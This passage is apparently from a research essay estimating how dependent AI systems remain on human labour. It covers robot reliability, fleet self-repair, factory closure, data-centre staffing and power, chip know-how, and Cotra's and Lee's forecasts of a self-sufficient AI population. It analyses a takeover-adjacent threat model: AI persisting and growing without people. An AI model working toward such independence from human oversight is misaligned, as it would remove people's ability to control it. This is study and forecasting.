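Companies chose the task, place and length of nearly all these trials, and they prefer jobs that their robots can do. Only 18% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and logistics, according to figures that Gasgoo cites, while most went to entertainment, education and data collection. Good factory results therefore come from a favourable selection of both robots and tasks.

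There is also no common log. The published accounts give different pieces of the information needed to calculate reliability.

| Trial | Length | Success rate | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW | 1,250 hours | Target of over 99% | Goal of none per shift |
| Agibot at Longcheer | 140 hours | Over 99.9% | Not stated |
| Xiaomi | 3 hours | 90.2% | Described as autonomous |
| Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz | Not disclosed | 96% | Not stated |
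| Figure 03 livestream | 200 hours | Not stated | Company denies teleoperation |
| Agibot in the shop | 24 hours | Not stated | Tracked, total not announced |

The success rates in this table are not a fair way to rank the robots, because their jobs differ in difficulty. A tablet always has the same shape and arrives in a known place, while a bracket may lie anywhere in a bin. A fairer comparison would have different robots do the same job for several weeks, with an outside observer recording every attempt and every minute of human help. Amazon's 100,000 labelled attempts show that a company can collect such data in a working warehouse.

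Customers see repairs that the public doesn't, so their decisions are some of the better evidence available on how reliable robots are. After the Figure 02 trial, BMW brought in Figure 03 for a harder job, picking parts in sequence and pulling a heavy cart (Figure AI, *F.03 Arrives at BMW*, 2026). BMW probably wouldn't have done so if the earlier robot had needed constant attention. But a car maker already employs technicians, so it can be satisfied with a robot that needs one twice a week.

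## Charging, repairing and building robots with robots

In the workplace trials, people were available to charge the robots, repair them and order new parts. Without those people, robots would have to recharge themselves, detect faults, replace parts, make the parts and eventually build new robots. Companies already sell robots that can recharge themselves, but there is much less evidence that robots can do the other jobs.

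### Swapping batteries

The humanoid that won Beijing's half marathon in April 2025 needed people to change its battery three times. A few months later, the Chinese company UBTECH introduced the Walker S2, a humanoid that changes its own. *UBTech unveils ‘world’s first’ humanoid robot to autonomously swap its own battery* (Edwards, 2025) describes how the swap works. The robot carries two 48-volt packs. When one runs low, after about two hours of walking or four of standing, the robot goes to a charging station, removes the used pack, puts it in a charging slot and fits a fresh one. The swap takes less than three minutes, during which the other pack supplies power. UBTECH says the robot can also choose to recharge instead of swapping, depending on how urgent its work is.

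A Walker S2 that walked day and night would need 12 battery swaps a day, taking up to 36 minutes in total, or 2.5% of its time. Other companies are improving ordinary charging. Agility's latest robots, for example, charge faster and work longer between charges, according to *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026).

Swapping a battery pack is easier than most repairs because the pack always has the same shape and the station doesn't move. It still has to work nearly every time. At 12 swaps a day, a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time would fail once every 83 days on average. Little independent evidence exists of the actual success rate. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports that UBTECH's partnerships with large technology companies have not gone beyond pilots and concept tests. Airbus, for example, describes its use of the Walker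 S2 as "early concept testing".

The packs also wear out. If each one lasts 1,000 charges, a robot that walks all the time will use up more than four a year. Automatic battery swapping removes a daily chore for people, but somebody still has to make new packs.

### How long the parts last

A robot's joints wear out as they bend. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Economist, reports that the company Reflex Robotics is aiming for joints that last 20 million bends. The working time this represents depends on how often a joint moves:

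working hours = number of bends / (bends per minute × 60)

At one bend per second, 20 million bends take about 5,600 hours, which is 231 days of continuous work or 2.7 years of 40-hour weeks. At ten bends per minute, the joint would last about 33,000 hours, or nearly four years without a break. Since 20 million is a target, the company's current joints presumably last for fewer bends.

A robot with many joints needs repair more often than any single joint does. If a humanoid has 30 joints that each last 5,600 hours, it will need a new joint about every 185 hours on average once the original set has worn out.

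Reports from companies suggest that early wear is a problem. In 2025 Tesla stopped buying parts for its Optimus humanoid after assembling about 1,000 robots. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Optimus boast in doubt as humanoid robot production plans halted* relays supply-chain reports that the joint motors overheated and that the transmissions, which carry force from the motors to the joints, had a limited lifespan. These reports are second-hand, but motors also overheated in the humanoids used in long races and teleoperation tests.

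Hands may be a worse problem. He Xiaopeng, who chairs the Chinese car maker XPeng, said in November 2025 that humanoids wore out quickly in tests when they tightened screws in factories. He added that a humanoid's hand costs as much as employing a worker for several years, according to gmt8press' *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots* (2025). XPeng is developing humanoids itself, so he had little reason to exaggerate these problems. Tightening screws is also a large part of repair work, so robots that repaired one another would wear out their own hands in the same way. Better touch sensors might help them grip more gently, but as Newman notes, the densest sensors cannot yet withstand heavy use.

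None of these accounts gives a lifetime in hours for a gear, a finger or a sensor. Agility, which listed its shares in November 2026, may provide more data. Black expects Agility's quarterly reports to cover mechanical problems, and they could include the failure count that the company has not yet published.

### Finding a fault and fitting a part

Robots can detect some of their own faults. During the 200-hour livestream, Figure's humanoids left the conveyor when their software found a problem. Robots can also find faults in other machines. The humanoid that patrolled a drug factory raised few false alarms, but its results don't show how many faults it missed.

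A robot may fail to diagnose itself if the fault affects the part that does the checking. For example, a robot with a blurred camera may not see that its camera is blurred. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a theoretical solution by Richard Laing, in which a machine has two parts that can each examine and rebuild the other. Two robots that inspect each other would be a practical version of this.

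Once a robot has found the fault, it has to replace the part. The closest factory evidence comes from Xiaomi's humanoid, which threads nuts onto pins in a car factory. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that the robot's success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in four months, one percentage point below the rate for human workers. At the line's pace, that would cut failures in an eight-hour shift from 37 to about 8.

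The improvement matters even more on a job with several steps. A robot fitting ten nuts would get them all right on the first try 36% of the time at the old rate and 82% at the new one. However, Xiaomi's engineers spent those four months on a single workstation with new, clean parts, unlike those in most repairs. The robot succeeded 90% of the time on two tasks the company added later, sorting side panels and folding parts bins.

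### A simple model of a fleet that repairs itself

A short calculation shows how much it matters if robots can do most repairs but not all of them. The numbers are invented for illustration. Each robot fails once every m working hours on average, so m is its mean time between failures (MTBF). A repair takes r hours of another robot's time, and a share q of failures is beyond the robots' ability to fix. Then

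share of all robot labour spent on repair ≈ r / m

A fleet of N robots has N/m failures per working hour and permanently loses q × N/m robots. Without new robots, it shrinks exponentially:

robots left after t hours = N × exp(−q × t / m)

time until half the fleet is gone = 0.69 × m / q

With m = 500, r = 10 and q = 5%, repairs take only 2% of the fleet's labour, but half the robots are gone after about 6,900 hours, or 290 days of continuous work. The table shows the results for other values, with each repair still taking ten hours.

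| Time between failures (m) | Failures beyond robots (q) | Labour spent on repair | Half the fleet gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 5% | 20% | 29 days |
| 500 hours | 50% | at most 2% | 29 days |
| 500 hours | 5% | 2% | 290 days |
| 500 hours | 1% | 2% | 4 years |
| 5,000 hours | 5% | 0.2% | 8 years |

Making robots fail a tenth as often extends the fleet's life as much as enabling them to repair nine-tenths of the failures they now can't fix. It also reduces the labour needed for repairs. If robots failed every 8 hours on average, as early rescue robots did, ten-hour repairs would take more labour than the whole fleet could supply.

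The model leaves out wear and common-cause failures. Wear would make a new fleet shrink slowly at first and then faster than the formula predicts. Common-cause failures could stop all the robots at once.

#### Spares and scrap

Spare robots delay the decline. In the main example, a fleet of 1,000 robots loses about 2.4 robots a day. One complete spare for each robot in service would keep the fleet at full size for m/q = 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, if the spares do not deteriorate in storage. After that, the fleet would start to shrink as it would have without spares.

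Robots could also take parts from robots that they can't repair. If half of the permanent losses come from dead computers and half from broken hands, one robot of each kind can be combined into a working one. With perfect salvage, the time until half the fleet is gone would double to about 580 days. Salvage helps less if nearly all the losses come from the same part, because few of the scrapped robots would then have a working one.

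#### New production

A fleet can last indefinitely only if new robots or newly made parts replace the losses. In the example, a fleet of 1,000 robots would need 876 new robots a year.

The average robot in the example works for 10,000 hours before it suffers a failure that nobody can fix. If robots do all the work, building its replacement must take fewer than 10,000 hours of robot labour, including mining, refining and making every component. If 90% of the robots' time goes to running power stations and data centres and 2% to repairs, that leaves only 800 hours of each robot's working life for building its successor.

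### Closure, or how much of itself a factory can make

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team designed a lunar factory meant to build a copy of itself. The design, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), starts with a 100-ton "seed" that mines lunar soil, extracts materials from it, makes parts and assembles them into more factory. The seed includes about 4 tons of mobile robots for assembly and repair, according to *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016).

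The team called its central problem closure. A factory has full closure if it can make all its own parts, has enough energy and can control its own work. A factory that people direct remotely therefore lacks full closure even if it makes every part itself. A factory with partial closure can make only a share of its parts, usually measured by mass, and somebody else has to supply the rest.

A factory must be able to make every part, and to make parts as fast as they are needed. A workshop that can produce only one robot hand a month, for example, cannot maintain a fleet that breaks two hands a day.

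#### When adding machines closes the gap

If a factory can't make one of its parts, its designers can add a machine that does. But the new machine has parts of its own, and some of these may need further machines. NASA's team pointed out that the process ends only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. If that average is f, the total grows to

final number of parts = original number / (1 − f)

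With f = 0.5, the factory ends up with twice as many parts as it started with. With f = 0.9 it ends up with ten times as many, and with f = 0.99 a hundred times as many. If f is 1 or more, the factory keeps growing without limit. Small differences in how self-contained the technology is can therefore greatly change the size of the factory.

The world's economy already makes all of its own machines, so full closure is possible at that scale, although people do much of the work. The team concluded that machines alone could in principle achieve full closure, but that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown.

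#### Why the last few percent are the hardest

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space estimated that factories that did not have to copy themselves could reach 90% to 96% closure. Engineers called the remaining 4% to 10% "vitamin parts", because the factory needs them in small amounts and cannot make them. NASA's team gave microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples.

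The team also calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. It needed between 2 and 14 kilograms to obtain more than 90% of the material. To obtain all of it, a factory designed around 18 chemical elements needed 45 kilograms, and one that used the 84 elements in the team's model of American industry needed nearly 3,000. The amount rises steeply because the last few elements are scarce in lunar soil. The problem would be smaller on Earth, where mines can use ores in which those elements are far more concentrated.

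The main difficulty in making chips is the equipment. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping* notes that chip-making needs heavy, advanced machinery that would take up much of a self-copying factory's resources. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for a small spacecraft that copies itself. The spacecraft would make some components on board but bring its electronics and solar cells from Earth. Bearings need far less equipment than chips, but their balls must be round to within a fraction of a thousandth of a millimetre, so a factory needs very accurate machines to grind and measure them.

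NASA's team did not list motors among the vitamin parts, but motors are a problem for humanoids. TechSpot's *Tesla temporarily halts mass production of Optimus robots citing design challenges* quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that the company had tried to use existing motors, actuators and sensors in Optimus and that "nothing worked for a humanoid robot at any price". Strong, compact motors also usually need rare-earth magnets, which Tesla had trouble obtaining in 2025 when China restricted exports. A robot workshop that could wind the copper wire for its own motors would still depend on a mine, a refinery and a factory for the magnets.

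Measuring closure by mass can make a factory seem closer to independence than it is. If robots can make 96% of a 60-kilogram humanoid by mass, they lack only 2.4 kilograms of parts, but those parts could include the chips and bearings it needs to move.

However, light parts are easy to store. In the fleet example, 2.4 of the 1,000 robots are lost each day. If each loss uses up a full 2.4 kilograms of vitamin parts, the fleet needs about 2.1 tonnes of them a year, which would fit in a lorry. A modest stockpile could therefore keep robots going for years without a chip factory, as long as they can make and fit everything else. It would not let the fleet grow for long, and it would not help with a fault that nobody foresaw when choosing the parts.

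### Lights-out factories

A lights-out factory can run in the dark because nobody needs to work on the floor. Some of these factories have made robots, so they are a precedent for machines that build machines, though even the early plans for them included people.

Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company FANUC planned to open near Lake Yamanaka in November 1980, where robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention". FANUC expected the plant to produce $70 million worth of goods in its first year with 100 supervisory staff, and $300 million worth five years later with 200 staff, less than a tenth of the workforce of an ordinary factory with the same output.

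A Japanese government study in the 1970s proposed a more ambitious factory, which would make about 2,000 different parts around the clock with a crew of ten, instead of the roughly 750 workers at the conventional factory it would replace. The savings were smaller in an American system already running at the manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand, where six computer-controlled machine tools could make about 500 different parts with three operators and a supervisor on each 12-hour shift. Freitas and Zachary report that making the same output manually would have taken about 30 machines and 30 operators.

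The Japanese figures were forecasts. Even if they had come true, cutting the workforce from 750 to 10 would have made the factory much cheaper to run but not independent. If the remaining ten cleared jams, changed worn tools and repaired machines, production would have stopped soon after they left. The factory would also still have had to buy its steel, bearings and electronics.

Such factories need few people partly because their engineers have removed almost all variety from the work. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* gives the example of a FANUC arm that welds the same joint on car frames thousands of times. An arm like that can help build a robot, but it could not repair one with a bent leg, because every damaged robot is different.

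### Robots that build themselves from modules

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), a Columbia University paper published in *Science Advances* in 2025, describes a different approach, in which robots replace entire modules instead of small parts. The robots are bars called Truss Links. Each is 28 centimetres long, can extend to 43 centimetres and weighs 280 grams. Magnets at the ends let the bars join at almost any angle.

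A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which helped it move down a slope about two-thirds faster.

The researchers also tested a repair. Each bar is programmed to shrink and withdraw its magnets when its battery runs low, so that it drops off the robot. In the test, the tetrahedron attached itself to a replacement, then shed its "dead" walking stick, which rolled away down the slope. The tetrahedron toppled over twice to get into position, picked up the new bar and was moving again after just over six minutes. The operators triggered the bar's shutdown sequence, so the robot did not have to find an unexpected fault.

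People made the decisions throughout. An operator controlled the bars from a keyboard, sometimes by starting short programmed movements. The bars had no cameras or other sensors to detect their position. The tetrahedron also needed a slope to pick up the new bar, and the flat shape needed a ledge and an obstacle to fold into a tetrahedron. The team made 37 attempts at this fold while it adjusted the course and the operator learned the controls. After the last adjustment, the team needed six more attempts to succeed.

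One robot could also help build another by reaching through a slot in a platform and lifting a flat arrangement of bars until it closed into a tetrahedron. The team tried various set-ups over 61 trials. The final set-up worked in three of ten attempts, and the causes of failure included operator errors, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections.

Hod Lipson, one of the researchers, explained the reason for the project in Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots* by asking, "Who is going to take care of these robots?" He thinks people will not be able to maintain all the machines that society comes to rely on. Modules are a sensible response, because detaching a whole bar is much easier than opening it up to change a gear. As long as there are spare modules, they would reduce q, the share of failures in the fleet model that robots cannot fix.

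The experiment is furthest from self-maintenance in its supply of modules. Each bar contains motors, batteries and electronics, and its materials cost more than $200. The robots can't make any of these parts or mend a broken bar. NASA's team warned in 1980 that self-copying becomes trivial if the parts are complex enough. Its example was a robot that copies itself just by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. The Truss Links do considerably more than that, but people still have to build every bar.

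## How many people the industry behind AI still needs

To survive without people, AI systems would need other machines besides robots. AI models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which sit in data centres, need electricity and cooling, and eventually have to be replaced. New chips come from plants that rely on toolmakers, chemical works and mines. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an interactive map from 2026, divides this chain into ten layers and plots 394 sites, including factories, mines and offices. It shows 109 stages with 213 dependencies between them. For example, Brazilian sugarcane ends up in a film inside GPUs, and molten tin produces the light that prints circuits on chips.

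People work in every layer of the industry behind AI. If they all stopped working, some layers would fail within hours and others would last for years, so the number of workers only partly shows how much the industry depends on them.

### How often AI hardware fails

Training a large model ties thousands of GPUs together so closely that one failure can stop them all. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, as *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recounts. That is one every three hours. For a single GPU, the average is

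16,384 GPUs × 1,296 hours / 419 interruptions ≈ 50,700 hours

or 5.8 years. Each GPU was fairly reliable, but there were so many that one was always about to cause trouble.

Newer figures are no better. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that Meta would have a failure every 18 minutes at that scale. That is one per 30,000 GPU-hours, or 3.4 GPU-years, although the two reports may count different events. Newer chips can also be less reliable than older ones. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), memory errors are about three times as frequent on Nvidia's H100 as on the A100, the model before it.

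The network can fail too. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link between a server and a switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would still have its first failure in under half an hour. Other parts keep working at reduced speed, which is harder to detect and can slow a training run for thousands of steps.

Software already handles most faults in large GPU jobs without a person. In a job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 78% of interruptions to hardware, most often to the GPUs' memory. Meta's software finds the faulty server, removes it and restarts the job from a saved copy. Engineers can also keep spare GPUs ready to take over. When the team deliberately caused about 1,500 faults, its diagnostic tool identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time.

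A few servers made arithmetic errors without reporting any problem, and each investigation still took engineers between several hours and several days. The engineers eventually traced 37 interruptions to seven machines.

Removing a bad server doesn't repair it. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2–5% of its AI hardware failed each month, and that many of these failures needed a repair by the manufacturer. If every failure needed such a repair and nobody made it, half the hardware would be out of use after 34 months at a 2% monthly failure rate, or 14 months at 5%. If only half of the failures needed one, it would take about twice as long. The chips also age, and AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years.

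Trained models would survive these losses better than a training run would. A copy running on eight GPUs would be interrupted about once every nine months at the Llama 3 rate, and its failure would not stop the other copies. Cotra also points out that AI systems could make their own code more efficient, so more copies fit on the same hardware. If they halved the computing power each copy needs, they could lose half their chips without losing any copies.

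### Who works in a data centre

Data centres employ few people for their size. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which supplies OpenAI, the developers guaranteed 57 jobs and expected about 100 from the first phase, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). These jobs include data centre technicians, turbine operators and maintenance workers. Oracle (2026) gives a much higher figure, typically more than a thousand people per AI site as operations grow. Oracle had reason to count broadly because it was answering doubts about whether data centres create local jobs, but a full campus also needs more people than a first phase.

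Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, falls between the two. According to Built In's *Inside the Multi-Billion-Dollar Infrastructure Deals Powering America’s AI Boom*, the campus is expected to have up to 900 full-time jobs and hundreds of thousands of GPUs. If that means 300,000 GPUs, there would be more than 300 for each employee. By comparison, Waymo needs about one remote agent for every ten cars, not counting its depot workers.

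A small staff can maintain this many chips because most repairs are short. If 2% of 300,000 GPUs failed each month, technicians would have 200 to deal with each day. At an hour each, that work would fill 25 eight-hour shifts a day.

Duke Capital Partners' *Data Center Operations Technician*, a job advert for the AI company xAI, lists the manual work technicians do. They diagnose and repair servers, swap network equipment, fix fibre-optic links, and install racks and connect their cables. They also take delivery of new hardware and remove the old.

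#### Robots as technicians

Meta has begun testing robots on some of these tasks. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED, describes two-armed robots that have practised swapping network cables in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Other robots restart servers or push loose components back into place. The cabling robots are still slower than technicians and work under supervision.

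A Meta worker thought a successful cabling robot could remove up to 80% of the work in some roles, which would still leave at least a fifth for technicians. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots are not equipped for the dense cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems. The simpler robots that check inventory can get stuck at corners, cannot tell a red warning light from a green one, and sometimes need people to move them between buildings.

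Microsoft has gone further in the laboratory, where a robot in its *CRAFT* project removed and replaced every connector on a switch from a GB200 system, the generation before the GB300. The team has also built a chopstick-like tool that one robot arm slides between dense cables to clear a space, so that a second arm can plug in the part. Microsoft reports a "high success rate" for inserting connectors but gives no number. Technicians have to do this work in a live data centre, where a pulled cable can stop a neighbouring server.

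Data centre operators keep some of the remaining human control by choice. In the Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2025* (2025), most operators would let AI analyse sensor data and predict maintenance needs, but would not let it control equipment or change settings. They may give AI more control as staff get harder to find. More than half of the respondents to the Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) had difficulty finding qualified candidates.

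Even a company with excellent remote tools can need people on site. In October 2021, a mistake during maintenance cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet and disabled the tools its engineers needed to fix the problem remotely. The company had to send engineers to the data centres, and its services were down for about six hours. A robot that takes its instructions over the same network would have been cut off too.

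### What would stop first

Electricity would probably run out long before the chips wore out. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that companies power data centres from the grid, from power stations built beside them, or both, and usually keep diesel generators as backup. Batteries supply power while the generators start, which takes a few minutes at most.

Diesel generators can keep a data centre running through a short power cut but not through a long absence of people, because they typically have only enough fuel on site for one to four days. A large generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a data centre that draws one gigawatt would use about 6 million litres a day. Supplying that would take 200 tanker lorries a day, each with a driver.

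How long the main supply would last without staff depends on the type of power station. No country has tested this, so the times in this table are rough estimates based on how such equipment normally works.

| Part of the chain | Time without people | What would probably end it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Hours to days | Machines run out of materials or need attention |
| Coal power | Hours to days | Nobody moves coal or clears ash and blockages |
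| Diesel backup | One to four days | Fuel runs out |
| Gas power | Days to weeks | A fault shuts down the station or its gas supply |
| Nuclear power | Days to weeks | Safety systems shut the reactor down after a fault |
| Hydroelectric, wind and solar power | Weeks to years | Storm damage, worn parts, or loss of the grid |
| AI chips | One to several years | Failed parts that nobody replaces |

A nuclear reactor can run for 18 months or more between refuellings, but its safety systems are designed to shut it down when something goes wrong, and people then have to find the cause and restart it. A typical nuclear power station employs several hundred people, compared with a few dozen at a modern gas-fired one. Many hydroelectric stations already run by remote control, and crews visit for maintenance.

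A power station in good order could also shut down because of trouble elsewhere on the grid. Grid operators keep supply equal to demand at every moment. Automatic controls correct small differences, but control-room staff deal with larger ones, such as the loss of a big power station. In the spring of 2020, New York's grid operator had about three dozen people live at its control centres so that they would not catch COVID-19. So few people could keep the control rooms running because the system's other workers, including power station staff and line crews, were still at work.

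Line crews are the hardest group to do without for long. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, thousands of workers took about 11 months to restore power to nearly all customers. Few storms do that much damage, but ordinary ones bring down lines every year. Without repairs, the damage would add up until the grid split into disconnected parts.

A data centre with its own power station would avoid some of these problems. Stargate Abilene, for instance, will initially rely on gas generators on site. It would still need gas from a pipeline and a working cooling system. Suppose that such a site depends on 20 pieces of equipment, and that each has a fault requiring a person once every two years on average. If any one of these faults stops the site, there is an even chance of a stoppage within 25 days:

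0.69 × 730 days / 20 ≈ 25 days

If each piece of equipment has a duplicate running beside it, and the site stops only when both have failed, the time rises to about 150 days. These numbers are invented, and duplicates do not help when a single cause, such as a loss of gas, stops both. But the example shows why a well-designed site might run for months without anyone touching it, and why it would be very unlikely to run for years.

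Solar panels with batteries could probably keep some chips running the longest. The Mount Pleasant campus includes a 250-megawatt solar project. Panels of that size produce perhaps 50 megawatts on average over day and night, which could run about 30,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling. That is a small share of the campus's chips but enough to run many copies of a model. The site would need far more battery storage than data centres normally have, and wiring that lets the panels work when the grid is down.

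### Chip plants and unwritten know-how

Failed chips eventually have to be replaced. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, employed more than 80,000 people at the end of 2024. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, employed more than 40,000. These figures exclude other chipmakers and toolmakers, as well as the thousands of suppliers that ASML buys parts from.

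Modern chip plants are already highly automated. Carriers on overhead tracks move silicon wafers between machines, which process them without anyone touching them. In the conversation with Cotra, Lee guesses that most of the routine work is already automated and that people are there largely because machines sometimes need fixing. If so, the remaining jobs are among the hardest to hand over to robots.

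Lee also doubts that AI systems would know how to do this work. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a certain problem. AI Impacts similarly notes that engineers pass on much of this knowledge through apprenticeship and that other organisations have found it hard to copy. Good robot hands would not solve the problem, since most people have good hands and still take years to learn a skilled trade.

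Cotra has two replies. First, companies will have trained AI to do this work before it has to manage alone, because automating the work is profitable. Demand for AI chips already exceeds what TSMC can make, and new plants need skilled workers who are hard to find. Second, AI systems may learn well enough to work things out for themselves. When something unexpected happened, they would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

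Lee agrees that companies will try to automate these tasks, but is less sure how much they would gain. If the machines limit how fast a plant can make chips, replacing its workers would save wages but not increase output much.

Cotra's first reply seems stronger for common problems than for rare ones. A plant that records every adjustment its technicians make turns some of their unwritten knowledge into training data, but a fault that occurs once in ten years may never appear in that data. An AI system would have to learn the rest by trial and error, which can be slow. An advanced chip takes about three months to pass through a plant, so if a mistake shows up only in the finished chip, the system would get about four chances a year to correct it. It could speed this up by testing many settings at once and measuring wafers along the way, as engineers do now.

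Lee's thought experiment is also harsher than the situation Cotra forecasts, because his newcomers start with only books and machines, while her AI systems and robots have already worked in the plants for years when the last people leave. The experiment is a good reason to think today's AI systems could not suddenly take over the chip industry, but a weaker reason to think they could not gradually learn to run it.

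### Why the last 1% of the work needs so many people

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest. A driverless lorry might cross a country without help but need somebody to unload it. Other work is spread across places such as telephone poles, forests and the crawl spaces under buildings. Lee argues that if AI systems need a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do what its machines cannot.

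The number of people therefore depends on the number of places as well as the amount of work. Suppose that 1,000 small sites have ten workers each, and that machines take over 99% of the work. The remaining work would fill only 100 full-time jobs. But if somebody has to be present at every site at all times, each site needs at least four people working 40-hour weeks, or more than 4,000 in total:

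1,000 sites × 168 hours / 40 hours ≈ 4,200 people

Automating 99% of the work would then cut the workforce by only 58%. Lee's argument is weaker where the work can wait. If a fault can go unrepaired for a week, one travelling crew can serve many sites, and so can a robot in a driverless van if it can do the repair.

Cotra and Lee disagree most about how far this number could fall. Cotra asked Lee about a future in which AI directs unskilled people through cameras and earpieces, so that no human needs expert knowledge. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but would take tens of millions of people. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might do nearly all the work, with only thousands of humans helping. Lee considered that implausible because the tasks are so widely spread.

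### Counting everyone

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's population of AI systems. She did not break the figure down, and called for someone to do so by mapping the whole production chain, including what people and robots do at each stage. She wants to know how many people "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs", and to track how that number changes.

Official job counts don't show how many people AI needs, even in data centres. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) gives 501,000 US workers in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026), a report for an industry group, gives more than a million in 2023. Neither figure separates AI from other computing. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) tracks a broader group that also includes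 web hosting and data processing firms. That group had 461,200 workers in March 2026, slightly fewer than in November 2025, although companies were building AI data centres quickly.

PwC also estimates that US data centres supported another 4.5 million American jobs in 2024, through their suppliers and what all these workers spent. This is one of the closest figures to a head count of the chain, but it measures something different from what Cotra asks about. More than half of the jobs are in services, and many exist only because workers buy meals, haircuts and insurance. Jobs in transport, manufacturing, construction, utilities and mining make up 16%, or about 720,000. The estimate also leaves out workers abroad, such as those in Taiwan's chip plants.

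PwC's figure probably far understates how many people AI depends on in some industries. It gives utilities only about 13,000 jobs, because this kind of calculation assigns jobs according to spending. If a data centre buys a tenth of the electricity from a power station with 100 workers, the calculation counts ten jobs. But the station might not run at all with only ten workers. Latitude Media argues that most of the work data centres create is in the energy infrastructure behind them, so job counts for the buildings themselves miss it.

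An industry that served only AI could also manage with fewer people than today's economy. It would not need to light homes or make chips for phones, so many power stations and factories could close. However, as long as it employed people, others would have to grow their food and treat them when they were ill. Tens of millions of people, including these supporting workers, is a reasonable guess, but nobody has ruled out a number several times higher or lower.

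Globaia has since mapped the stages of the chain, which is part of what Cotra asked for. It rates how fragile each stage's supply is, using factors such as how many companies can do the work, and marks 32 stages as chokepoints, where one company, country or site controls most of the supply. The map does not include the number of workers, the tasks they do by hand or how long each site could run without them. Much of this information is in companies' shift rosters and maintenance logs. Cotra expects that, even with those records, there will be a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are.

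## Forecasts of how fast the gap will close

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Under this forecast, if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AI population could probably keep growing for centuries. Timothy B. Lee sees less than a 10% chance of a self-sufficient AI population within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

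### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra thinks poor software is the main reason humanoid robots are not very useful yet, and she thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would make existing designs useful almost at once. Factories already produce tens of thousands of these robots a year. Lee would not be surprised if AI systems were clever enough within ten years, but he expects their bodies to hold them back. He doubts robots' hands are good enough and points out that a human body can work for decades in all sorts of places and heal its own cuts.

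Forecasters also disagree about how long it will take to deploy capable robots widely. In a conversation with Cotra, Lee estimates 10 to 20 years from the first humanoid with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because the industry is not heavily regulated, already automates its own work, and could buy suppliers that were slow to adopt robots. Even if Cotra and Lee agreed on the date of the first capable robot, their forecasts could be more than a decade apart.

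Lee's main example is Starship, whose delivery robots worked well when he visited six years earlier. He expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. Lee suspects that thin profits and maintenance work slowed their spread. Clara Collier, the moderator, replied that companies have a much stronger incentive to automate a chip plant than a lunch delivery.

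Cotra's forecast also includes a route without ordinary robots, in which very intelligent AI directs laboratory research to produce tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. She thinks it is hard to show that this is very unlikely. Lee thinks this technology could take decades to develop. Evidence about robots can therefore settle only part of their disagreement.

### What a learning curve can predict

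Cotra asked Lee whether, if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year, it would be right to extrapolate, as people do for solar panels and batteries. Lee agreed that this works for manufacturing cost. In many industries, cost falls by a roughly constant share each time cumulative production doubles:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − r)^n

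If r is 20%, a $100,000 robot will cost about $8,600 after eleven doublings.

Robots may not need to become that cheap. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Unitree already sells its child-sized G1 humanoid for around $13,500.

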